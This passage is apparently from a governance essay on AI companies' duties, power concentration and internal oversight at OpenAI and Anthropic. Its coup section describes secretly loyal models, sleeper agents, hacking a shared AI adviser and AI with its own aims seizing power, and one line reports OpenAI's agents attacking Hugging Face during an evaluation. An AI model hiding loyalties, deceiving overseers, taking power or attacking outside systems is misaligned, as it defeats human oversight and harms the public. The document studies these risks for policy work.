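An elected government has a much better claim to make such a decision than Anthropic does. But Lazar's other questions apply to governments too. The order does badly on how power was used, because officials never defined the national security concern and gave users no chance to object. It does only moderately well on who decided, because many of the people who lost access can't vote in American elections. American regulation of AI would have the same problem, although Congress could reduce it by consulting allies and giving foreign users some way to appeal.

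The order also complicates the claim of regulatory capture. Trent quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's joke that Anthropic's fear-mongering had finally succeeded when export controls restricted its own models. If the company had been trying to get the government to protect its business, it had failed badly.

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department was about whether the company could limit the government's use of Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

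Anthropic can be seen either as putting its own judgement above an elected government's on a matter of national defence, or as a supplier declining to sell its product for two purposes. The second view is more convincing as long as the department can buy from someone else. The department could turn to other frontier developers, whereas Google and Apple left health officials with no good alternative. If only one company had a capability the military needed, its terms of sale would start to work like law, and its claim to be an ordinary supplier would be much weaker. Either way, Congress is a better place to set limits on surveillance than a contract.

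### Helping to build public authority

A middle position, between letting the companies decide and telling them to stay out, is that a leading company's first duty in steering AI is to help create a public authority that can overrule it. On this view, the company's responsibility to steer goes beyond taking care with its own models, but it has no right to decide for others.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest how a company could begin before there is a law. It would first publish who can stop a dangerous system and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. It would then sign a contract giving an outsider that power, and finally a law would make the arrangement permanent. Any company can take the first step alone, without slowing down or revealing its technical secrets.

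A review of 50 older safeguards found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among the banks and only later became law. This is encouraging, but people remember the safeguards that lasted, so the review may have missed many that failed. Anthropic's promise to pause was also one company's rule, and Anthropic withdrew it before any law could replace it.

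Biologists offer a good precedent because they acted first to limit the dangers of their research, but only for a few months, and a public body then took over much of the job. In 1974 American researchers agreed to pause recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

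It is hard to say what a company should do when governments don't act. Sometimes governments are just slow. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Slowness is a good reason for temporary measures, such as a contract with an outside evaluator that ends once a regulator exists, but it doesn't justify a company making itself the permanent authority. A company that finds officials too slow could also help them by giving them early access to its models and paying into a fund that they control and use to hire experts.

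A government may also consider a slowdown and reject it, as Trump did. Anthropic could still delay its own model or admit evaluators without his permission. It can also keep trying to persuade Congress and the states, since the president isn't the only representative of the public. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. But the company has no right to impose the slowdown he rejected by secretly degrading its rivals' tools or organising an unlawful private agreement.

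A serious drawback of this position is that, if every government refuses for long enough, a company may have no authorised way to stop a rival from building something dangerous. It could warn people, sue, withdraw its own help and stop contributing to the race, but all of that might fail. Lazar's exception for a good enough end could then seem to justify sabotaging the rival's systems. But every other developer could claim the same exception. If each of the five had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that sabotage was necessary, there would be a 41% chance that at least one attacked.

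## Concentration of power in the leading companies

A company that could sabotage every rival's systems would be dangerous even if it never did so, because everyone else would be relying on its restraint. No AI company is known to have that much power, but many people think the leading ones already have too much. They may be worried about any of three kinds of power. Market power lets a few companies set the terms on which everyone else uses AI. Political influence lets companies shape the laws that should restrain them. Coercive power would let a few people take over a state, or keep control of one, whatever its citizens wanted.

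### Market power

To sell frontier AI, a company needs chips, data centres, data, skilled staff and a way to reach users. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how companies with more computing power can build better models, which attract customers whose money pays for still more computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the sensitive goods whose export the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

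The developer with the best model doesn't necessarily have the most market power. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, and Anthropic rents computing power from Google, which sells a competing model. Marciniak adds that models from different companies may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so customers can have less choice than they seem to.

Marciniak doesn't think a company violates anyone's rights just by being large. He sees the greatest danger when a service is important to people's economic or social lives, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can have them reviewed. When Anthropic secretly gave AI researchers a weaker model, the decision was opaque, but the researchers could have switched to a competitor if they had known. A tax office that had built its systems around one model would find switching much harder. Competition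 law, rules that make different companies' systems work together, and public funding for researchers' computing power can all help.

### Political influence

The AI industry funds both sides of the debate about regulation in American elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This network of political committees favours lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These donations may partly offset each other, but politicians could still hear more about AI from the people who build it than from anyone else.

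Officials also depend on the companies for expertise. Universities could provide an independent view, but Marciniak warns that those relying on a few companies for computing power may drift towards research that suits the companies' platforms. They may also be unable to test claims about a frontier model without help from the company that made it.

A government whose offices rely on a company's models has another reason to be lenient with the company, because it would hesitate to block those models. When Anthropic had to switch off two models in June 2026, public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a similar danger in depending on AI companies for tax revenue. Governments funded by oil often become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes, and the same might happen to a government that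 got most of its revenue from AI companies.

This influence has limits. In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which it would be unlikely to do to a company it feared. Some political influence is also unavoidable if a leading company has a duty to argue for better laws. That influence is less worrying when the company argues in public, where opponents can reply, than when officials have no other source of advice.

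### How a few people could take over a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about coercive power. Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

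The argument starts from the idea that AI could replace the people whose cooperation anyone now needs to hold power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help, while an AI system trained only to obey would not refuse. In 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon left office within a year.

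There could also be a very large number of AI workers. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have enough chips by 2030 for about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Even a million expert hackers and strategists would be a formidable staff, though the copies would need robots or drones to replace soldiers.

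The next premise is that these systems could be loyal to a few people. This might happen openly. For example, an army in a hurry might buy robots whose developer had trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which took priority. In some situations, the robots would follow an illegal order from the head of state.

Power could also become concentrated in secret. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would then make their successors loyal to him too, until one of them was controlling military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. Davidson and colleagues admit that this sort of deception is still basic and easy to discover. A plotter today would also need a lot of technical work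 from staff, who might notice the plot or reveal it. That protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, although people at Anthropic were still overseeing the AI-led work in August 2026.

Finally, a few people might have sole access to the best systems. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, the cost of developing a frontier model was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which could force companies out of the market. But the computing power needed to match a given level of performance was falling to a third each year, so poorer developers could often catch up with an old frontier model within a year or two.

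That delay would matter much more if AI sped up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Access could also narrow inside the company. Executives might restrict the best models for security reasons but exempt themselves, and human researchers would no longer need access to do their jobs.

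A plotter might not need all of this, because real coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. In one of the paper's scenarios, most officers in a largely human army use the same AI adviser. A few of them hack it so that it tells everyone else a coup already has broad support, and nobody resists.

Sole access is the premise most closely tied to being in the lead, and the evidence for it is mixed so far. Companies have models that outsiders can't use, but OpenAI came close to matching Mythos within weeks of its announcement, and there is little sign that leads are compounding. At today's pace of progress, a plotter with a lead of a few weeks would face rivals with nearly the same tools. If AI research became fully automated, the same lead could be a large enough advantage for the plotter to succeed.

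A company might also gain control of a country without a coup. Davidson and colleagues mention that an AI monopoly could grow faster than the rest of the economy until it legally owned most of the country's resources. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay written in a personal capacity, describes companies whose AI systems negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can. Competition would push human managers and owners to give up control, and a few people might end up with extraordinary power. Market power would then have turned into something like coercive power without anyone having to give an illegal order.

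### Objections to the coup argument

The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will change institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even powerful inventions take decades to spread, because organisations have to change how they work and are slow to trust new technology with dangerous tasks. If they are right, armies won't put AI in control of their weapons soon, and legislatures will have time to respond. Davidson and colleagues accept that loyal AI becomes a serious danger only once governments and armies use it widely. But a company with sole access to excellent hacking tools wouldn't need anyone else to adopt them. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection to the premises about replacement and loyalty than to the one about access.

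Another objection is that a plotter would have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the paper, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI with its own aims to seize power instead, because the plotter couldn't easily use other people to control it. This risk might deter a sensible executive, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and an AI takeover could be worse than the coup.

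The proposed safeguards are also weakest against the people they are most needed to constrain, since a chief executive can order staff to delete a log or cancel an audit. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this but think safeguards would still help. They argue that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, which safeguards can prevent, and that other powerful people would object to losing a check that protected them. This is plausible, but it gives little reason to think safeguards would stop someone determined to seize power.

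I find the objection about governments harder to answer. Heads of state are on the list of likely plotters, so giving a government more control over a company can reduce the danger from the company but increase the danger from the government. Davidson and colleagues want both the executive and the legislature to oversee AI projects. They also want companies' contracts to limit how governments use AI, since a government can't change a contract by itself. Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department over such limits shows that a government can punish a company for insisting on them, or buy from another company.

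### One leader or many rivals

According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman warned in September 2026 that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI or if power became concentrated in one person or company. Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. A company with a long lead has time to be careful, but nobody is close enough to stop it from abusing its position. If several companies are close together, they can keep each other in check but are more likely to race.

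Some invented numbers illustrate what is at stake. They are based on the assumptions that the two dangers are independent and, in the last column, that safeguards prevent two-thirds of seizures of power.

| Leader's lead | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Chance that someone seizes power | Chance of either | Chance of either, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 1% | 21% | 20% |
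| 6 months | 10% | 3% | 13% | 11% |
| 2 years | 5% | 15% | 19% | 10% |

The medium lead is safest without safeguards, while the two-year lead looks slightly better with them. But a long lead would also weaken the safeguards, because outside auditors would understand much less about AI than the company they were auditing. If the safeguards stopped working at a two-year lead, the chance of disaster would go back up to 19%. A leading company can't assume that promises that work while a rival is close behind will still work once the company is far ahead.

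OpenAI favours having many rivals, arguing that competition keeps power from concentrating. Its *Built for broad benefit* argues that spreading power is safer because more of the world can then help to build defences. But OpenAI's November essay also says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which could push governments to favour one national champion.

Giving many people access to AI is different from having many companies supply it. The Deep View reported that in April Altman contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he didn't propose a wide range of competing providers, and that OpenAI could remain a central supplier under his plan. Access gives people useful abilities, but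 if a billion people use a model that one company can change overnight, that company still has most of the power.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for spreading AI. Trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, they say, concentrates power and creates single points of failure, so they think society should put more effort into resilience, such as better defences against hacking. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that the frontier is becoming "permissioned", so that researchers need a company's approval to work on it. He says that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

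Aviation supports only part of his case. Investigators publish what they learn from crashes, but airlines still restrict who can fly their planes. Similarly, an AI company can publish how its model failed without giving everyone the model. Spreading AI widely works well when defenders benefit from it at least as much as attackers, which is probably true of most uses but much less likely to be true of designing a virus.

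Even a large number of companies may fail to check each other if they all rely on the same developer's AI. Davidson and colleagues note that an army could buy from several suppliers that all used one developer's AI to build their products. A hidden loyalty in that AI could then affect every supplier. Two independent developers would be a better check than ten companies that relied on a single developer.

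### A single allied project

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. They would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it went well, and eventually bring in the remaining projects. He argues that this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving development to large technology companies or to separate national projects. Since the partners wouldn't be racing each other, they could also spend more time on safety.

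A centralised AI project would put more capability under one authority than any company has today. Davidson and colleagues accept that centralisation could reduce racing and improve security, but recommend avoiding it unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Outsiders would struggle to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and the project's own audits might rely on AI that was itself disloyal. The project would also have less reason to share its best models, because no competitor could take its customers.

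They suggest making it less dangerous by having the legislature approve senior appointments, letting several companies sell access to the models, and including allied governments in oversight. In 1943 the Quebec Agreement set up a committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians to oversee joint work on nuclear weapons. An allied AI project would need something stronger, because an ally with only a seat on a committee could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June. Allies would be better protected if some of the data centres were on their own territory.

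Belfield's plan also depends on his assumption that progress will continue to come largely from computing power. He says the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5 at low cost, which suggests the assumption may not hold. If outsiders could catch up that cheaply, the project would concentrate power without ending the race.

### Duties to limit itself

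A leading company can make its own power harder to abuse before anyone settles how many developers there should be. The further ahead it gets, the more reason it has to do so. Four of the measures that Davidson and colleagues recommend are especially relevant.

A leading AI company should log how its staff, including the chief executive, use its best models. Someone who asks a model to help build a version without safeguards may be planning something terrible or running a legitimate safety test. The company could allow the request, record it and check whether it fits that person's job. It could also require several people to approve anything that uses a lot of computing power. Logs create a legal risk for the company because a court could demand them as evidence against it, but that risk is also part of why they act as a check on executives.

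A leading company should also make secret loyalties in its models hard to create and easy to find. It can put different teams in charge of different stages of training, so that no team can build in a loyalty alone, and have several people review the code. Once training ends, it can compute a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model's weights, and store it with outsiders. The fingerprint can reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that was there from the start. To find that, auditors need to see how the company trained the model. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, a team that could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with access to the training data succeeded.

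The company should share access too, but how widely depends on the capability:

| Capability | Who should share in it |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Several government bodies, as overseers |
| Hacking | Defenders of the most important systems first, then others |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors and public evaluators |
| Political strategy and general advice | The public where possible, otherwise staff, auditors and all political parties |

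Finally, the leading company should submit to outside checks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could inspect logs and confirm that nobody has special access. The evaluators will need good AI of their own, because a disloyal model can't audit itself reliably. A close rival's model could do that job, which is one benefit of competition.

The best time to accept these limits is before anyone has a long lead. In 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could be sure of being ahead a year later, so each had a selfish reason to want strict rules for the leader. A company that is two years ahead will no longer have that reason.

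### Whether a leader can steer without concentrating power

Publishing safety research, giving warnings and arguing for laws don't give a company any more control over other people. A company that delays its own training even gives up some power, at least for a while.

Withholding a finished model is more complicated, because it leaves the company with a capability that few others have. Anthropic reduced this problem with Mythos by sharing the model with defenders, much as Davidson and colleagues recommend for hacking tools. It could have gone further by letting a public body help choose the defenders. Its later 14-day wait also helps, because a company gains less from keeping a new model private if it doesn't use the model for capability research.

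The two duties conflict when a capability is too dangerous to share widely. If every organisation with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and about 5% with five. Five organisations that answer to different people could still monitor each other and the leading company quite well. So the company can often meet both duties by choosing a few independent partners, including some that it can't easily pressure.

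A company may object that limiting itself would let someone worse take the lead, such as a careless rival or an authoritarian state. That is a serious argument against a long pause, but logging internal use and admitting auditors should take far less time, so a company could do both and still stay ahead. If it says that it needs secrecy and unrestricted executive access to beat a dangerous rival, outsiders should ask why they ought to trust it with the same power.

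The duty to prevent a catastrophe will sometimes still conflict with the duty not to concentrate power, as when a company believes the only way to prevent one is to take control of its rivals' systems. Irreversibility doesn't settle which duty should take priority, because a catastrophe and a dictatorship backed by AI could both be permanent. But the company can refuse to seize power whatever anyone else does, whereas its plan to prevent the catastrophe works only if it is right about the danger, its rivals and its own future behaviour. That is a strong reason to put the duty not to concentrate power first, and to seek help from people who can refuse.

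## Who inside the organisation answers for it

A company can't reliably limit its own power, or meet its other duties, unless somebody can overrule its executives. When it ought to hold back a dangerous model, a particular person has to see the test results, decide that they are bad enough and give the order. If the chief executive can dismiss that person for giving the order, or never passes on the results, nobody can carry out the company's duty.

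Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which depends on whether anyone can monitor and stop an AI system, from institutional control, which depends on whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A company could have a reliable way to shut its system down but nobody with the authority to use it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to solve this problem by giving power to people who would not profit from the company's success.

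### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Until 2025, OpenAI was a business controlled by a non-profit board. The company told investors that the non-profit's main beneficiary was humanity, and it stated in its 2018 Charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The independent directors held no shares. On paper this was close to ideal, because a small group with a duty to the public could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's permission.

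On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The four said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many also had money at stake, since staff had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within the week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

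OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone stay and work for his successor. If they had refused to reinstate him, most of the staff might have resumed the same research at Microsoft, whose directors had no special duty to humanity. The board could have destroyed OpenAI without slowing AI down much, because another rich company was willing to take on the work.

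A board might still be able to stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about the safety of the company's products. It found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him. Directors who could show staff evidence of a serious danger might have kept the support of many more of them.

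The directors would have needed to get that evidence, though. Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information will struggle to build a case against him, and if they act without one, they look arbitrary.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Charities can't simply give away their assets, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to object on several conditions, some of which concern who can refuse what:

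- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and can order extra safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may observe meetings of the company's board but can't be a member of it.
- The attorneys general receive notice before major changes to this structure.

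These conditions are stronger than the old arrangement in one important way. In 2023, the board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it threatened everyone's job. The committee can hold back a single model without disrupting the rest of the company, so employees have much less reason to revolt.

However, the separation between the two boards is weak. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the people choosing the company's directors were largely choosing themselves. The conditions required the Foundation to have at least two directors without seats on the company's board within a year. The power to halt a release also applies late in a model's development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when there was no release to halt.

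Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI went ahead with it seven months later. The new structure was still in place in autumn 2026.

Musk's position shows why the law mostly leaves this job to public officials. He owned a competing AI company, so a victory for the mission would also have helped his business. The attorneys general have no such conflict, but they have many other charities to supervise and few staff who could tell whether a frontier model is safe.

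### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust as the company's main innovation. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors but pays it nothing. Its trustees are meant to be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security, with no financial interest in Anthropic. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader.

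The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus gives them no power to dismiss Dario Amodei directly. They have to elect directors who will do those things. This keeps the trustees out of daily management, but they can act only through directors who may come to disagree with them.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), describes the company's board shortly before it listed its shares. The board had seven seats, of which the Trust could fill four. It had filled three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two seats, and an investors' representative held one. If the board split three against three, Anthropic's chief executive had the deciding vote. The Trust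 could therefore appoint a majority of the board, but while it left its fourth seat empty, its directors could not outvote the others.

The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms. Outsiders can't fully assess the Trust because its governing agreement is private. According to loops, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation doesn't allow other shareholders to override the Trust, so any procedure for dissolving it would have to be in the private agreement.

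### What a public benefit corporation must weigh

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware law leaves that balance almost entirely to the directors. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't reach a decision that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Suppose a three-month delay would cost Anthropic $10 billion in sales and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. The directors may choose either course. The law will protect them from shareholders who wanted the money if they delay, and it will probably protect them if they go ahead.

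So the legal form permits restraint without requiring it. That is still useful, because Anthropic's directors can't use the excuse that the law forces them to put profit first. OpenAI's conditions are stricter on paper, since its directors aren't supposed to weigh profit against safety at all. But a director who wants to release a model can usually persuade himself that the release serves the mission.

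People who might suffer from Anthropic's decisions can't sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and in a private company they need to own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would have cost $30 billion. Now a group could qualify by buying about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. It would probably lose, because directors have so much freedom, but it could make them explain a decision in court.

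### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus is unusually open about how caution could hurt Anthropic's business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports the company's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Tech Trenches quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

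These warnings give Anthropic's executives more freedom to slow down. Someone who bought shares after reading them can't easily claim to have been misled if the company later withholds a valuable model.

Anthropic did not promise that the caution would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company used the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page document and admitted that it might not achieve that purpose.

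In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the prospectus commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators but makes the rest of its pacing plan depend on the whole industry. He also understands Anthropic to be saying that its core business plan is to automate AI development, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He may be right about the tone, but Anthropic disclosed one delay in the same document and announced its 14-day wait five weeks later, so it was evidently prepared to do a little more alone than he expected.

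Anthropic's spending commitments could limit it more than its shareholders do. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while the company's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was $35 billion. If the directors stopped the company's growth for several years, it would still have to pay most of that money.

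A three-year pause might ruin Anthropic, but the company can easily afford a six-week one. At the higher rate, six weeks of payments would come to about $7 billion, and Anthropic had roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It would also keep selling its existing models while it delayed the next one.

### What the listing changed

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the company had five classes of stock:

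| Class | Holders | Votes on general shareholder matters | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% in total | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects certain directors | No |
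| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each co-founder who remains involved has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on general matters. They would keep this power even if they sold their own shares, because the 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company acknowledged this arrangement would make it harder for shareholders to remove directors or for another company to force a merger.

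The Trust gained much less. Anthropic says the Trust elects a majority of the board, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects only three directors by itself. Shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders are likely to control the committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Listed companies normally need independent directors on their nominating committees, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because of the Trust's power over the board.

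The founders and the Trust must therefore agree on a fourth director. The Trust can keep the founders from filling the board with allies, but it can't build its own majority against their wishes. If they can't agree and the seat stays empty, the board could split three against three. The chief executive would win that vote if the old rule about ties still applies.

The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust if employees support them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges carrying more votes. Employees also work for the founders, which makes them poorly placed to settle a dispute between the founders and the Trust.

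Once most of the founders have left, their Class F share will disappear and the Trust will have much more control. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to take over the board. But Mowshowitz points out that this is likely to happen well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. The Trust could therefore gain its full power only after the most important decisions have been made.

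Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point. That seems right, but four founders acting together don't need to fear losing a shareholder vote, so they can't say that investors made them race. If they failed to slow down when they should have, they would be mostly responsible.

The founders have a personal interest in speed. At the offer price, Dario Amodei's 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and each of the other founders had nearly as much. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but that would still leave Amodei with about $4 billion from these shares. A donor may also want the shares to rise to have more to give.

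### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has almost the same access to a developer's staff and systems as an employee. In September, Amodei said these evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models behave as intended. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. By the end of November, he had written that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

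METR had started work at Anthropic a month before Amodei's promise. Its access had already allowed it to publish a report on the speed of the company's progress, with information that no outsider could have worked out from released models. But the report was redacted, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence anyone else could see.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out most of what makes those supervisors effective. A bank can't stop a supervisor's pay after a disagreement. Supervisors have a known sequence of steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend if the bank ignores them. An evaluator with a desk in the building and the right to publish has none of these advantages. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could tell in October, no AI company had named anyone outside it who could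 stop anything.

The objection about pay applies less to METR than it might to others. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. But it still depends on the companies to let it in. Without a law requiring access, it can work inside a company only as long as the company allows, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models would lose a lot by being shut out.

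Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the companies pay into a common fund under independent management. Evaluators would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board and finally to an outside body, with a deadline at each stage. They could block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the proposal.

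There is a reasonable case for not giving evaluators the power to stop a project. Researchers may speak more freely to a visitor who can't cancel their work, and a company can accept evaluators sooner if it keeps control. But this works only if somebody else can act on what the evaluators find. Amodei's proposed law would give that power to a government agency. Until it passes, a worried evaluator can complain to Anthropic or to the public, but neither has to act.

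A power to stop is also useless if nobody uses it. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but they never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Close ties between a regulator and a company can be even worse. American regulators let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and 346 people died in two crashes.

### Who can refuse, and what they know

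Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Nothing similar is known to happen before a frontier training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking every company "Who could say no?" and accepting an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others could measure and a means of stopping that somebody has used or tested. They would rather hear an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process.

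The existing arrangements compare as follows:

| Who | What they can block | What they can see | How secure they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | The appointment of company directors | Mostly what executives report | Legally secure, but in 2023 staff and Microsoft could defeat it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model | The company's safety and security practices | Its chair has no seat on the company's board |
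| Anthropic's Trust | A board made up of the founders' allies | Unclear, because its agreement is private | No financial stake, but founders and employees may be able to overrule it |
| Four of Anthropic's founders | Anything that needs a general shareholder vote | Nearly everything | Their votes don't depend on the shares they own |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Nearly what an employee sees | The company can end their access |

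The people with the best information generally have little power to act on it, apart from the founders, whose decisions most need checking. The simplest improvement would be to have embedded evaluators report to people with more power, namely Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee, without going through the chief executive. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets to competitors.

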